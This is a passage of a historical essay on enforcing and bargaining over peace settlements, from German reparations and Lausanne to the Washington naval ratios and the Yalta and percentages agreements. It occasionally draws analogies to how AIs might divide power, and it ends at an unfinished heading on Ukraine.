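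Marks disputes the claim by Germany's defenders that reparations caused the inflation. She argues that prices were rising before Germany paid any reparations, rose fastest when it was paying little, and were most stable in the late 1920s, when it paid the most. She also cites government records suggesting that German leaders delayed tax and currency reform in 1922 and 1923 in the hope of lowering the reparations bill. Her argument is convincing about the payments themselves, but fear of future payments could also have weakened the currency.

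The Ruhr occupation is Marks's best example of enforcement that worked. It yielded nearly 900 million marks after expenses, when she thinks the alternative was nothing, and Germany ended its passive resistance. But France could not repeat it, because Britain had opposed the occupation, the franc was falling, and the French government needed loans from American bankers who wanted no more sanctions. At the London conference of 1924, France gave up most of its means of coercion.

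Germany then met its obligations under the Dawes Plan almost in full, largely because it borrowed at least as much abroad as it paid. It later defaulted on many of these loans. Marks argues that Germany's real problem was unwillingness to pay. The British expert Sir Josiah Stamp had estimated that taxing Germans as heavily as people in the victorious countries would produce a surplus of more than 4 billion marks a year, but he doubted that Germany could transfer so much abroad.

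The order of events fits this explanation best. The victors gave up their means of coercion in 1924 and withdrew their troops from the Rhineland in 1930. Germany stopped paying reparations soon afterward, then rearmed, then moved its army into the territory the Allies had left. Each step was less risky than it would have been a few years earlier.

But the other two theories partly explain why the terms were not enforced. France could not hold down a stronger neighbor alone, and Britain was unwilling to help enforce terms that much of its public thought unfair. In the example of the loser with a 40% chance of winning, the victors could have kept its share at 10% by keeping its army weak, or by ensuring that it would lose more from a challenge than it could gain. So lopsided terms can last, but only while somebody is willing to enforce them. The enforcement theory therefore does not require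 shares to match strength, but it suggests a practical advantage in matching them, since each side then has less to gain from a fight and the others need less force to deter it.

### Sèvres and Lausanne

The Ottoman Empire had fought on Germany's side, and in August 1920 the sultan's government signed the Treaty of Sèvres. The treaty took away the empire's Arab provinces, gave Greece eastern Thrace and control of the area around Smyrna (now İzmir), and promised an independent Armenia and possible self-rule for the Kurds. It also put Turkish finances under foreign supervision and the straits between the Mediterranean and the Black Sea under an international commission.

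The sultan's government signed the Treaty of Sèvres, but a rival nationalist government under Mustafa Kemal in Ankara rejected it. The nationalists defeated Armenia in late 1920, made a separate agreement with France in 1921, and drove the Greek army out of Anatolia in 1922. The Allies had never ratified Sèvres, and in July 1923 they signed a replacement at Lausanne. Turkey recovered eastern Thrace and full control of Anatolia, and it escaped foreign supervision of its finances. Marks notes that Sèvres had limited Turkey's reparations because the country was losing so much land, and that Lausanne abolished them.

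Lausanne came much closer than Sèvres to dividing territory in proportion to power. Turkey kept the land its army could hold and gave up the Arab provinces, which it could not retake. Its main borders have lasted for more than a century with few changes. The terms matched the strength each side had just shown in war, so neither had to guess the other's. But the war that revealed this strength did terrible harm, which a value handshake is supposed to avoid.

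What a state would commit to a particular dispute also mattered more than its total power, as with Russia in Poland at the Congress of Vienna. Britain and France together were far stronger than Turkey, but after four years of world war neither would fight another large war in Anatolia.

The new treaty, signed at Lausanne, achieved stability by sacrificing the interests of the excluded parties. It did not mention an Armenian state or Kurdish self-rule. Under a separate agreement of January 1923, Greece and Turkey carried out a compulsory population exchange that uprooted more than a million people, most of them Orthodox Christians from Turkey.

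### West Germany after 1945

The victors of the Second World War at first treated Germany much more severely than the victors of the First had. They required unconditional surrender, abolished the central government, divided the country into four occupation zones and tried many of its leaders. Poland and the Soviet Union took the land east of the Oder and Neisse rivers, and millions of Germans fled or were expelled from there and from elsewhere in eastern Europe. Yet the three western zones became West Germany in 1949, which turned into a stable ally of the countries that had occupied it.

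Enforcement theorists can point out that foreign troops stayed in large numbers and left no chance of a quick revolt. But the western powers soon made cooperation worthwhile too. American aid began to arrive in 1948, and in 1952 West Germany joined France and four other countries, as a full member, in placing their coal and steel industries under a common authority. In 1953 it agreed to repay part of its interwar debts in return for access to international credit, with some payments postponed until German reunification. In 1955 it regained most of its sovereignty and joined NATO with an army of its own.

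West Germany thus gained rights as it grew stronger. The Allies had also made concessions in the 1920s, but usually after a German default or crisis, and each one looked like a victory over the treaty. After 1945 West German leaders could present new rights as the result of cooperation. They also did not have to sign a dictated peace, as the leaders of Germany's new democracy had in 1919, when nationalists blamed them for accepting the terms. In 1945 the victors took power themselves and were answerable for the harshest measures.

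The case does not prove that strict control followed by generosity will reconcile a defeated power. The division of the country left West Germany much smaller than the Germany of 1919, and the United States and the Soviet Union were both far stronger than any European state. West Germany also feared the Soviet Union and needed American protection, so unlike the Germany of the 1920s, it had a reason to accept foreign troops. Even so, West Germany took decades to accept some of the terms. It did not recognize the Oder–Neisse line as Poland's western border until 1970, and a reunited Germany confirmed the border in a final treaty only in 1990.

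## The Washington naval ratios, 1922–1936

On 6 February 1922, at the end of a conference in Washington, five victors of the First World War (the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy) agreed how many tons of capital ships each could have. Capital ships were battleships and battle cruisers, the largest warships of the time. None of the five had defeated another, and any of them could have refused and gone on building, so the limits were negotiated, unlike those the Treaty of Versailles had imposed on Germany. The agreement resembles a set of merger weights more closely than the settlements of 1815 or 1919 do, because each party received an explicit number.

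The treaty text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), contains these limits:

| Power | Capital ships, in tons | Ratio | Share of the five fleets | Aircraft carriers, in tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 | 30.6% | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 5 | 30.6% | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 | 18.4% | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 | 10.2% | 60,000 |
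| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 | 10.2% | 60,000 |

Many accounts, including Nedved's *Impact of Yardley* (2023), give the ratio for France and Italy as 1.75. That would be correct if the American limit were 500,000 tons, as the United States first proposed. The limits applied to the fleets the powers would have after replacing their older ships. Until then, each power could keep specific named ships, which for Britain initially totaled 580,450 tons.

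### Counting existing strength

The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference on 12 November 1921 by proposing that the main naval powers stop building capital ships and scrap many of those they had. He based each country's share on its existing strength. In a State Department telegram to Tokyo that month, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, he argued that a ratio based on general assumptions about national needs would lead straight back to competitive building. He had a point, because it was easier to count battleships than to agree on how large a navy Japan needed.

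Counting the ships still required decisions. Hughes counted only capital ships, leaving lighter ships and submarines for later, and he counted unfinished ships in proportion to the work done. Including unfinished ships mattered because the United States was building seven battleships and six battle cruisers, according to Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994). Suppose one navy has ten finished ships and ten half-built ones, and its rival has seven finished and two half-built. The rival has 70% of the first navy's strength if only finished ships count, but 53% if each half-built ship counts as half. Hughes told his ambassador that his method put Japan nearer to 50% of the American figure than to 60%, so he considered 60% generous.

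The hardest case was the *Mutsu*, a new Japanese battleship. The Americans had listed it for scrapping as unfinished, but the Japanese insisted that it was finished. According to the blog Naval Gazing (2018), the compromise let Japan keep the *Mutsu*, the United States complete two ships that were already more than 90% built, and Britain build two new ones. The American and British limits rose from 500,000 tons each to 525,000, and Japan's from 300,000 to 315,000, which left the ratio between them unchanged.

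France did badly because it had concentrated on its army during the war and built few large warships. Its delegates first demanded 350,000 tons, according to the encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*, and accepted half of that partly because of concessions on cruisers and submarines. Existing strength is easier to measure than need, but dividing by it favors countries that have built recently.

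### Why Japan asked for 70%

Japan wanted 70% of the American figure. The historian Sadao Asada, in a chapter of Goldstein and Maurer's book, explains that Japanese planners expected an American fleet crossing the Pacific to need at least a 50% advantage over the defenders. They gathered from a confidential American war plan that Tokyo obtained in 1920, and from other intelligence, that the US Navy thought it needed the same margin. A Japanese fleet 70% the size of the American one would leave the Americans 43% stronger, short of that margin, while a 60% fleet would leave them 67% stronger, above it. The break-even point was a ratio of about 67%, between the two governments' figures, so a small difference in the ratio seemed to decide who would win a war.

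Japan's chief delegate, the navy minister Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, decided almost at once that Japan had to accept 60%. The country was in a postwar recession, and in 1919 he had told a parliamentary committee that it could not compete with the United States in building ships. His chief naval adviser, Vice-Admiral Kato Kanji, also thought American industry was overwhelming, but he concluded that Japan needed a larger fleet in peacetime because the United States could quickly turn its wealth into warships once a war began.

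Counting ships afloat is a good measure of strength only if a war would end before new ships were ready. In a longer war, the ships each country could build would also count, and by that measure Japan had much less than 60% of American strength, so the quota was generous. The two admirals could therefore agree on every fact about both navies and still disagree about what share Japan should accept.

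### What the intercepted telegrams revealed

The Americans had a good idea of how far Japan would compromise because a secret codebreaking office under Herbert Yardley was reading Japanese telegrams. The U.S. Army says his team deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages in a few months and learned the lowest ratio Japan would accept. NSA's *The Black Chamber* (2021) calls the intelligence "of mixed importance" because some translations arrived after the press had reported the same news. By 7 December the Hokitika Guardian (1921), a New Zealand newspaper, had printed a report that an advisory council in Tokyo had approved the 5:5:3 ratio. Even so, the NSA credits the decrypts with helping the Americans hold Japan to its minimum.

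It is hard to know how much the telegrams changed the result. Hughes was already calling 60% essential in November, and Kato Tomosaburo had decided to accept it. But the telegrams removed any reason for the Americans to offer more. Suppose that, to save the conference, the United States would secretly have accepted 65% for Japan, and Japan would secretly have accepted 60%. Both would prefer any figure in that range to an arms race, and their relative strength does not determine which one they should choose. If only one side knows the other's limit, it can claim the whole difference. In this example, the difference would have been 26,250 tons, about the size of an older battleship.

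Scott Alexander's two AIs only need to agree on who would probably win a war. At the Washington conference, the size of each fleet was largely public, but the smallest share Japan would accept was a valuable secret. A division can therefore look proportional to strength even though the exact shares depend partly on which side kept its secrets better.

The office closed in 1929. Yardley, out of work, published his story as a book, which sold well in the United States and abroad. Japanese readers could learn from it that the Americans had known Tokyo's instructions while negotiating.

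### Fewer ships but a stronger position at home

Kato Tomosaburo accepted the 60% ratio in return for an agreement that the United States, Britain and Japan would not build or enlarge fortifications or naval bases on many of their Pacific islands. The American limits covered Guam, the Philippines and the Aleutians, but not Hawaii. The British limits covered Hong Kong, but not Singapore, which lay just outside the zone. Japan accepted the same limits on Taiwan and several smaller island groups, but could fortify its main islands freely.

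Kato thought the American bases mattered more than the fleet ratios, and the arithmetic supports him. Ten American ships against six Japanese is a 67% advantage. If one of the ten stayed behind or was under repair in Hawaii, the advantage would fall to 50%, the least that either navy thought an attacker needed. Without a large, well-defended base in the western Pacific, the Americans would probably have been short of more than one ship in ten. In 1927 an American admiral, Hilary Jones, told the Japanese that even a fleet half the size of America's would practically give them parity in their home waters. He was arguing against raising their quota, but his claim also suggests that a fleet 60% the size of America's was enough for local superiority.

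Washington gave up little by this concession. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* agrees with Hughes that Congress would have refused to pay for major bases in Guam and the Philippines during peacetime. Both governments could therefore gain from the trade, since Japan highly valued an American promise not to build bases that the Americans did not expect to build anyway. The people of Guam and the Philippines were excluded from the bargain, although the United States secured the ratio partly by agreeing to limit the defenses of their islands. Japan conquered both territories in the Second World War.

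### Why the ratio felt like an insult

Kato Kanji objected to the American offer on principle as well as because of the danger. He thought a sovereign nation was entitled to equality, so 70% was already a concession. He called the offer an "unequal treaty", a serious charge in a country that had regained control of its own tariff only in 1911. On the day Japan accepted 60%, he wept and shouted that war with America had begun, but Kato Tomosaburo wired Tokyo that Anglo-American coercion was a fantasy.

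The senior Kato had the better strategic argument. In 1928 a confidential Japanese navy committee concluded that the Washington treaty was on the whole advantageous because it restrained Britain and the United States, which could easily outbuild Japan. But the public could readily see that Japan had a lower ratio than the other two, and understanding the benefits of an unfortified Guam required some knowledge of naval strategy.

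Officers had practical grievances too. The treaty led to large personnel cuts, and the naval academy's entering class of 1922 was less than a fifth the size of the previous one. Fleet commanders tried to make up for the missing ships with dangerous night exercises. In August 1927, four cruisers were involved in collisions during one exercise, causing 120 casualties. Kato Kanji, who commanded the fleet, told his officers that they needed more of this training.

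### The race moves to cruisers

The treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but did not limit their number. Navies soon built cruisers of the maximum size. In 1927 Time counted fourteen such ships for Britain, four for Japan, three for France and two each for Italy and the United States. These counts included ships under construction, such as both of the American ones.

At a conference in Geneva that summer, the United States wanted to apply the Washington ratio to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Japan now proposed basing the quotas on existing strength plus the ships it had already authorized, which would have given it slightly more than 70% of the American total. In 1921 Hughes had defended existing strength against Japan's claims of need, but now that the same rule favored Japan, the Americans insisted on 60%. The conference failed over a separate dispute between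 Britain and the United States about cruisers, so Japan and the United States never had to settle theirs.

They did so in London in 1930. Japan went there with three demands, including a strong preference for a large submarine fleet.

| Japan's demand | Result in the London treaty |
|---|---|
| 70% of the American total in cruisers, destroyers and submarines | 69.75% |
| 70% in heavy cruisers | 60%, but the United States would delay three ships, keeping Japan slightly above 70% until 1936 |
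| 78,000 tons of submarines | 52,700 tons, equal to the American limit |

The five powers also agreed not to start replacement capital ships from 1931 to 1936, according to NavWeaps' text of the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. Japan's civilian delegate, Wakatsuki Reijiro, thought he had won the substance of all three demands. Japanese naval experts disagreed, partly out of pride and partly because they planned to use submarines and heavy cruisers to wear down an American fleet as it crossed the Pacific. A good overall percentage did not make up for a shortage of either type.

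The Japanese delegates bargained as bitterly among themselves as they did with the Americans. Wakatsuki bypassed the delegation's naval members by sending secret telegrams to the foreign minister, but the navy's codebreakers read them. When a finance official spoke about the cost of ships, Rear-Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, threatened to hit him. The prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, forced the agreement through with the emperor's encouragement, and the delegates signed it on 22 April. In November a gunman shot Hamaguchi, who later died of his wounds.

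### Why Japan left

Unlike China under its unequal treaties, every party to the Washington treaty had the right to end the agreement by giving notice. The treaty would last until at least the end of 1936, and two years' notice from any party would end it for all five. Japan gave notice in December 1934, then demanded parity at a second London conference and walked out in January 1936. The Washington limits and nearly all of the London ones expired on 31 December 1936. Japan had therefore ended the ratios lawfully, whereas Germany had broken the arms clauses of Versailles.

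One explanation is that the limits had failed because navies could build other kinds of ships. The political scientist Hedley Bull, whom Goldstein and Maurer cite, observed that limits on big-gun ships encouraged work on aircraft carriers and submarines. This explains why the powers had to negotiate again, but it is a poor explanation for Japan's departure, because the London treaty had limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines four years earlier.

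Changes in power may better explain Japan's departure, though they point in different directions. The United States had built less than its quotas allowed. In 1930, before the London treaty, Kato Kanji calculated that Japan already had 74% of the American strength in auxiliary ships and more than 80% in heavy cruisers, so a 60% quota looked increasingly out of date to him. But American industry was still far larger, and a race would eventually favor the United States. If Japan's leaders had compared only how many ships each side could build, they should have kept the treaty. Their departure suggests that a party may reject a quota even when it would probably do worse without one.

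Resentment of the ratio helps explain Japan's decision to leave the treaty, but it was already intense in 1922, twelve years before Japan gave notice. Control of the navy changed in those years. Kato Tomosaburo, who could overrule his subordinates, died in August 1923, and none of his successors had the same authority. After the London treaty, the navy minister Osumi Mineo forced out or retired several senior officers who supported limits. Domestic politics therefore explains the timing best, and resentment of the ratio gave Kato Kanji's faction the cause it organized around.

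The disagreement over China made compromise harder still. Kato Kanji believed that only Japan's navy kept the United States from dominating China, and Japan's seizure of Manchuria in 1931 widened the disagreement. Andrade's *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937* (1966) finds that governments at the naval conferences of this period were less likely to agree on limits when the antagonism between them was deeper. In 1922 Kato Tomosaburo could accept fewer ships because he thought Japan could avoid a war with the United States, but officers who expected that war had much less reason to accept them.

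## The percentages agreement and Yalta, 1944–1945

In October 1944 Winston Churchill and Joseph Stalin divided influence over five countries by percentage, without settling what the percentages measured. The Washington naval treaty, by contrast, had divided warship tonnage, which anyone could measure. In February 1945, at Yalta in the Crimea, Churchill, Stalin and President Franklin Roosevelt promised free elections to the peoples of liberated Europe. Neither meeting produced a workable division of power within any of these countries, but the wider separation of Europe into Soviet and Western spheres lasted until 1989.

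### Two records of one evening

Churchill reached Moscow on 9 October with his foreign secretary, Anthony Eden. The Red Army was already in Romania and Bulgaria. Woodward (1971), in *British Foreign Policy in the Second World War*, explains that Churchill wanted British control in Greece and some say in Bulgaria, Hungary and Yugoslavia.

The famous version of that night, from Churchill's memoirs, is reprinted in the International Churchill Society's *80th Anniversary of Churchill, Stalin, and the "Naughty Document"* (2024). Churchill wrote a list of countries and percentages on a half-sheet of paper and pushed it across the table, and Stalin ticked it with a blue pencil. Churchill then suggested burning the paper, because they might seem cynical for settling the fate of millions so casually, but Stalin told him to keep it. The paper survives, and its figures, which CVCE's *The division of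 Europe, according to Winston Churchill and Joseph Stalin (1944)* lists, match those in the memoirs.

The official British minutes mention neither the paper nor any percentages. In the Wilson Center's *Record of Meeting at the Kremlin, Moscow, 9 October 1944* (1944), the two leaders agree only that Russia has the major interest in Romania and Britain in Greece, and that the two countries are equally interested in Hungary and Yugoslavia. But in the Soviet minutes, according to the notes in LSE's *Record of the meeting at the Kremlin, Moscow* (1944), Churchill introduces a "rather dirty and rough paper" on the distribution of influence and predicts that it will amaze the Americans.

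British officials seem to have softened the record elsewhere too. Churchill wanted to bring the leaders of Poland's government in exile from London to negotiate with the rival Polish committee Stalin supported. In the Wilson Center's text he says they could be "forced to settle", but in LSE's text he says "persuaded".

Both governments hid the agreement. On 25 October 1944, a member of Parliament asked whether Britain and the Soviet Union had decided to set up separate zones in the Balkans after the war, and the minister answered only "No, Sir" (Hansard, 1944). Churchill could have called this literally true, since he regarded the percentages as a wartime arrangement. Until 1989, Soviet historians denied that there had been an agreement, according to Constantiniu's *Acordul de procentaj Churchill-Stalin in documentele sovietice* (2008).

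Churchill's memoirs also make the bargain sound more complete than it was. He claims that he and Stalin settled everything in the time it takes to write it down. But according to the British minutes, Stalin disputed Britain's interest in Bulgaria later that evening, and Woodward places Stalin's blue tick next to the figure for Romania, so Stalin may not have accepted the whole list.

### Bargaining over the figures

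Eden and the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, met the next evening and spent much of their time bargaining over percentages. The table shows the Soviet share in each offer, based on the Wilson Center's *Record of Meeting at the Kremlin, Moscow on 10 October 1944* (1944) and Woodward's account of 11 October. Nobody proposed changing Romania's 90% or Greece's 10%.

| Proposal | Hungary | Bulgaria | Yugoslavia |
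|---|---|---|---|
| Churchill's paper, 9 October | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| Molotov, 10 October | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Molotov's "limit", later that evening | 75% | 75% | 60% |
| Eden's counter-offer | 75% | 80% | 50% |
| Molotov, 11 October | 80% | 80% | 50% |

Molotov was willing to trade influence in one country for influence in another. He would accept 50% in Yugoslavia if he got 90% in Bulgaria, but he would want more in Yugoslavia if he got less in Bulgaria.

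Molotov and Eden based their claims on sacrifice, geography and past services, not on who would win a war. Molotov argued that Hungary bordered the Soviet Union, that the Red Army had suffered heavy losses there, and that its soldiers would not understand an equal split. Eden replied that Britain had been at war with Bulgaria for three years, while the Soviet Union had been at war with it for 48 hours. He also pointed out that Britain had armed Tito, the communist leader of the Yugoslav resistance. But he conceded that Britain's share in Bulgaria should be smaller because Soviet troops were there.

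Eden told Molotov that he did not care much about the figures. He wanted British officers to have a real role in the Allied Control Commission that would supervise Bulgaria under its armistice. A circular from the USSR People's Commissariat for Foreign Affairs (1944) describes the result for Soviet diplomats without mentioning the Balkan percentages. The Soviet command would direct the commission until Germany surrendered, and British and American representatives would then take part under a Soviet chairman. Molotov also wrote to Eden that the Soviet command would keep the leading role after the surrender. In return for giving up thirty percentage points in Hungary and five in Bulgaria, Britain received a place on a Soviet-led commission.

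### What could 80% of Bulgaria mean?

Molotov sometimes treated a percentage as a share of decisions. When Eden suggested a three-member commission with a permanent Soviet chairman, Molotov objected that this would give Britain and America 33% each and the Soviet Union 34%, when it was asking for 90%. But if a body decides by majority, a side with 51% of the votes can decide everything and gains nothing from having 90%. The minority's share matters only if some decisions need the minority's consent or if the minority controls some matters alone. Eden said that Britain's 10% in Romania was "almost nothing".

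Other interpretations would have given the power with the smaller percentage something definite. Molotov explained that 60–40 in Yugoslavia meant the Soviet Union would not interfere on the coast but would have more influence in the interior. In March 1945 the British ambassador in Moscow, Archibald Clark Kerr, wanted the Soviet Union to be responsible for Yugoslavia's ground forces and Britain for its air force and navy, according to a note in LSE's *Record of meeting at the Kremlin, Moscow* (1944). The two governments never adopted a common definition.

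Churchill's own definition of the percentages was the vaguest. In a memorandum of 12 October, which Woodward quotes, he wrote that they expressed the "interest and sentiment" of the two governments, did not fix the number of seats on any commission, and were only a guide for the rest of the war. The day before, he had drafted a letter to Stalin, which he never sent, admitting that diplomats would find the percentages crude and even callous. The letter also proposed letting every country have the form of government its people wanted, which is hard to reconcile with assigning 90% of the influence to a foreign power.

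Some of the confusion may have begun in the meetings themselves. Averell Harriman, the American ambassador, reported that Churchill and Stalin frequently talked at the same time during the visit, sometimes about different subjects.

The Poles were negotiating over a more concrete percentage in Moscow that week. The exile government wanted half the posts in a new Polish government, and the Soviet-backed committee offered it a quarter. Ministries are easy to count, but a quarter of the ministries is much less than a quarter of the power if the other side controls the police and the army. Two AIs would face the same difficulty if they agreed on merger weights but not on what the weights multiplied.

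### Armies and results

The figures can be compared with the armies' positions in October 1944 and with who governed each country at the end of 1948.

| Country | Soviet share, first and last figures | Armies in October 1944 | Position at the end of 1948 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romania | 90% | Red Army in control | Communist state; the king abdicated under pressure in December 1947 |
| Greece | 10% | Germans leaving, British arriving, communist-led resistance strong | Non-communist government fighting a civil war with American aid |
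| Yugoslavia | 50% | Tito's Partisans and the Red Army advancing on Belgrade | Communist state, but Stalin had broken with Tito in June |
| Hungary | 50%, then 80% | Red Army fighting its way in from the east | Communists in control |
| Bulgaria | 75%, then 80% | Red Army in control | Communist state; the government had hanged the main opposition leader in 1947 |

People disagree about whether the paper produced these results. Hi-story Lessons' *The Moscow Percentages Agreement* says a signed secret agreement began the Iron Curtain and the spread of communism in Eastern Europe, but neither leader signed anything, and the Red Army had occupied Romania before Churchill arrived. The National Interest's *The Yalta Myth* instead argues that the figures accurately reflected military realities, with more than 300 Soviet divisions in Eastern Europe. The historian Roberts thinks Soviet policy on spheres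 of influence combined calculation about security and power with a good deal of improvisation. On his view, the Moscow bargain could have affected what Stalin did next even if it was not part of a fixed plan.

Romania and Bulgaria do not show whether the percentages or the armies decided who gained control, because both favored the Soviets there. Hungary and Yugoslavia are better tests because Churchill's paper gave each an equal split. Hungary, which the Red Army occupied, came under communist control anyway. Yugoslavia had a strong army of its own, and neither outside power controlled it for long. Churchill complained to Stalin in April 1945 that events there did not feel like a fifty-fifty arrangement. In both countries, the outcome matched the military situation much more closely than the percentages.

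The best evidence that the percentages agreement mattered comes from Greece. In December 1944 British troops fought the communist-led resistance in Athens, while the Red Army stood just across the border in Bulgaria. Stalin neither helped the Greek communists nor protested publicly. The International Churchill Society presents this as Stalin honoring the agreement. Some historians think he had decided to leave Greece alone before Churchill arrived in Moscow, in which case the agreement only confirmed his decision. Even so, that confirmation let Churchill send troops to Athens with less fear of a Soviet response.

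The agreement restrained Britain too. In March 1945, after the Soviet Union had forced a change of government in Romania, Churchill told Roosevelt that his Moscow bargain made it hard to protest, because Stalin had kept his side of it during the fighting in Athens. The agreement made the British government protest less, though it probably did not decide who would rule Romania.

### What the three leaders agreed at Yalta

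When the Yalta Conference opened on 4 February 1945, the Red Army held most of Poland and had reached the Oder, about 40 miles from Berlin. The leaders agreed on a voting formula for the future United Nations Security Council, but they spent more time on Poland than on any other subject.

The leaders at Yalta set Poland's eastern border close to the Curzon Line, which British diplomats had proposed in 1920. This left the Soviet Union with most of the Polish land it had seized in 1939 under its pact with Hitler. Poland would receive German land in the north and west as compensation, and a peace conference would decide how much. The 1815 settlement at Vienna had also moved Prussia west to suit Russia, but Prussia had a delegation there, while no Polish government took part at Yalta.

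Stalin had already recognized the communist-led committee as Poland's provisional government. The three leaders agreed that it should be "reorganized" to include democratic leaders from Poland and abroad, then hold free elections by secret ballot as soon as possible. They did not say how many new ministers it needed or who would supervise the vote. Admiral William Leahy, Roosevelt's chief of staff, told the president that the wording was so elastic that the Russians could stretch it a very long way without technically breaking it. Roosevelt agreed, but said it was the best he could do for Poland at the time.

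In a more general Declaration on Liberated Europe, the three governments promised to help freed peoples form representative interim governments and hold early elections. The declaration had no independent means of enforcement. The governments would consult about joint action only when all three agreed that conditions required it, so the Soviet Union could block action by denying that there was a problem.

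A secret agreement on the Far East also divided Chinese rights. Stalin promised to enter the war against Japan two or three months after Germany's surrender. In return, the Soviet Union would get southern Sakhalin and the Kuril Islands from Japan, a naval base at Port Arthur, a privileged position in the nearby port of Dairen, and a share in running Manchuria's main railways. Outer Mongolia, a Soviet-backed state that China still claimed, would keep its existing status.

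The Yalta agreement required Chiang Kai-shek's consent to the terms on Mongolia, the ports and the railways, which Roosevelt would try to obtain when Stalin advised him to. But it also declared that the Soviet claims would be "unquestionably fulfilled" after Japan's defeat, with no exception if Chiang refused. Chiang's government accepted most of the claims in a treaty of 14 August 1945, five days after the Red Army invaded Manchuria. In exchange, the Soviet Union recognized it as China's government.

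Roosevelt agreed to these terms because his military advisers expected very heavy casualties in an invasion of Japan and nobody had yet tested an atomic bomb. The Soviet share depended on how badly the United States needed help in February 1945, and it would probably have been smaller if the leaders had met in August. The Soviet Union returned Port Arthur to China in 1955, ten years after the treaty.

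### Elections inside a sphere of influence

A foreign power guaranteed most of the influence in a country cannot allow free elections there unless it is confident that its friends will win. Stalin could not be confident of this in Poland, where the Soviet Union had deported hundreds of thousands of people and murdered thousands of captured officers. He could not count on it in Romania or Hungary either, since both had fought against the Soviet Union for most of the war.

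The two promises came into conflict in Romania within three weeks of Yalta. At the end of February, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Andrei Vyshinsky, flew to Bucharest and demanded that King Michael dismiss his prime minister. A communist-dominated government took office on 6 March. This plainly violated the Declaration on Liberated Europe, though it was consistent with the 90% Soviet share in the percentages agreement.

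Hungary held a reasonably free election in November 1945. The communists won about 17% of the vote, and the Smallholders, a moderate party with rural support, won 57%. Under Soviet occupation, the communists still obtained the interior ministry and used the police to break up the Smallholders' majority over the next two years. In Poland, the government delayed the election until January 1947 and falsified the results.

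Stalin thought the Western leaders were applying a double standard. He wrote to Churchill in April 1945 that nobody had consulted the Soviet Union about the governments of Greece and Belgium, and that he had not asked them to, because he understood how important those countries were to British security. He expected the same treatment in Poland. The Moscow bargain gives his complaint some support, although Poland was not on Churchill's paper. But he had also signed the declaration at Yalta, and the outcomes of the elections in Belgium and in Greece in 1946 were much less controlled than in Poland.

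The percentages agreement benefited Stalin and Churchill, who each had a reason to observe it because a breach in Romania might provoke one in Greece. The declaration mainly protected Poles, Romanians and Hungarians, who had no comparable way to retaliate.

### Peace between the blocs and force inside one

Churchill had intended the percentages to last until a general peace conference could settle Europe's future. The conference never took place, and the agreement had no expiry date or revision procedure. By 1949 the division of Europe was much firmer than anything in the agreement, with Germany split into two states and the United States committed to defending Western Europe through NATO.

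The division did very well if judged by peace between the great powers. American and Soviet forces did not fight each other in Europe between 1945 and 1989, despite serious crises over Berlin. A clear line probably helped by making it obvious which moves would start a war, but it is hard to give the division most of the credit. Both sides had nuclear weapons from 1949, and a war would have been catastrophic wherever they had drawn the line.

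The arrangement depended on force inside the Soviet sphere. Soviet tanks put down an uprising in East Germany in 1953. In 1956 they crushed a revolution in Hungary, killing about 2,500 Hungarians, and some 200,000 people fled the country. The Soviet Union and several of its allies invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968 to stop a reforming communist government. Poland's own government imposed martial law in 1981, under heavy Soviet pressure. Western governments protested each time but did not send troops, because doing so would have risked a world war. Their restraint kept peace between the blocs but left people in the Soviet bloc without outside protection.

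In the Western sphere, civil war continued in Greece until 1949, and Britain and then the United States helped the government win. But in most of Western Europe, foreign armies neither removed governments nor kept them in power after they lost elections. France withdrew from NATO's military command in 1966 without being invaded, whereas Soviet troops had invaded Hungary in 1956 after it tried to leave the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet alliance.

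The Soviet sphere in Eastern Europe collapsed because Soviet leaders would no longer use force to keep it, although the Soviet Union still had far more military power than Poland or Hungary. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader from 1985, wanted to reduce military spending and improve relations with the West, and he made it increasingly clear that he would not send troops to save allied governments. In June 1989 Solidarity, the Polish opposition movement, won nearly every seat it was allowed to contest. Communist governments across the region fell by the end of the year, mostly without bloodshed, although more than a thousand people died in Romania.

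Some of the terms lasted longer than the Soviet sphere of influence. Poland's eastern border is still close to the line the three leaders chose, even though the Soviet Union, which demanded it, no longer exists. After the war, the authorities expelled or resettled millions of people to match the new borders. This made the borders more stable than the Soviet-backed governments, but it caused terrible suffering to people who had no say.

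### Was Yalta a rotten compromise?

The philosopher Avishai Margalit discusses Yalta in *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010). He generally admires compromise and thinks people should often give up some justice for peace. But he argues that they should never agree to establish or maintain a regime of cruelty and humiliation that does not treat people as human beings. He calls such an agreement a "rotten" compromise. A bad bargain or an unfair border is not enough by itself to make a compromise rotten.

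Margalit defends the wartime alliance with Stalin. He considers both Stalin's and Hitler's regimes evil, but thinks Hitler's was worse because it rejected the idea of a shared humanity on which morality depends. His argument for fighting beside Stalin does not automatically justify handing people over to him, as one of the agreements made at Yalta required. It provided for the return of Soviet citizens whom the Western armies had liberated. British and American troops forced many to go, and some killed themselves to avoid it. The Soviet authorities sent many of the returnees to labor camps.

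One reply to the charge of rottenness is that Roosevelt and Churchill could not have established or maintained a regime they had no power to prevent. The Red Army already held Poland, and without an agreement the Poles would have had the same rulers and no promise of elections. On this view, the leaders acknowledged Soviet control and tried to soften it. Though the promise was broken, it gave the opposition and foreign governments a public standard to appeal to.

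The reply is fairly strong for Poland, though it does not explain why Britain and the United States recognized the new Polish government in July 1945, which gave it a legitimacy that the Red Army could not provide. The reply fails for most of the forced returns, because Western forces held the prisoners. Officials excused those returns on the grounds that the Red Army had overrun German camps holding thousands of British and American prisoners, and the two governments feared that Stalin would delay sending them home. That is a serious reason, but Margalit's prohibition is meant to apply even then, so anyone who accepts the excuse has to reject the absolute form of his rule.

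### "A new Yalta" in the debate over Ukraine

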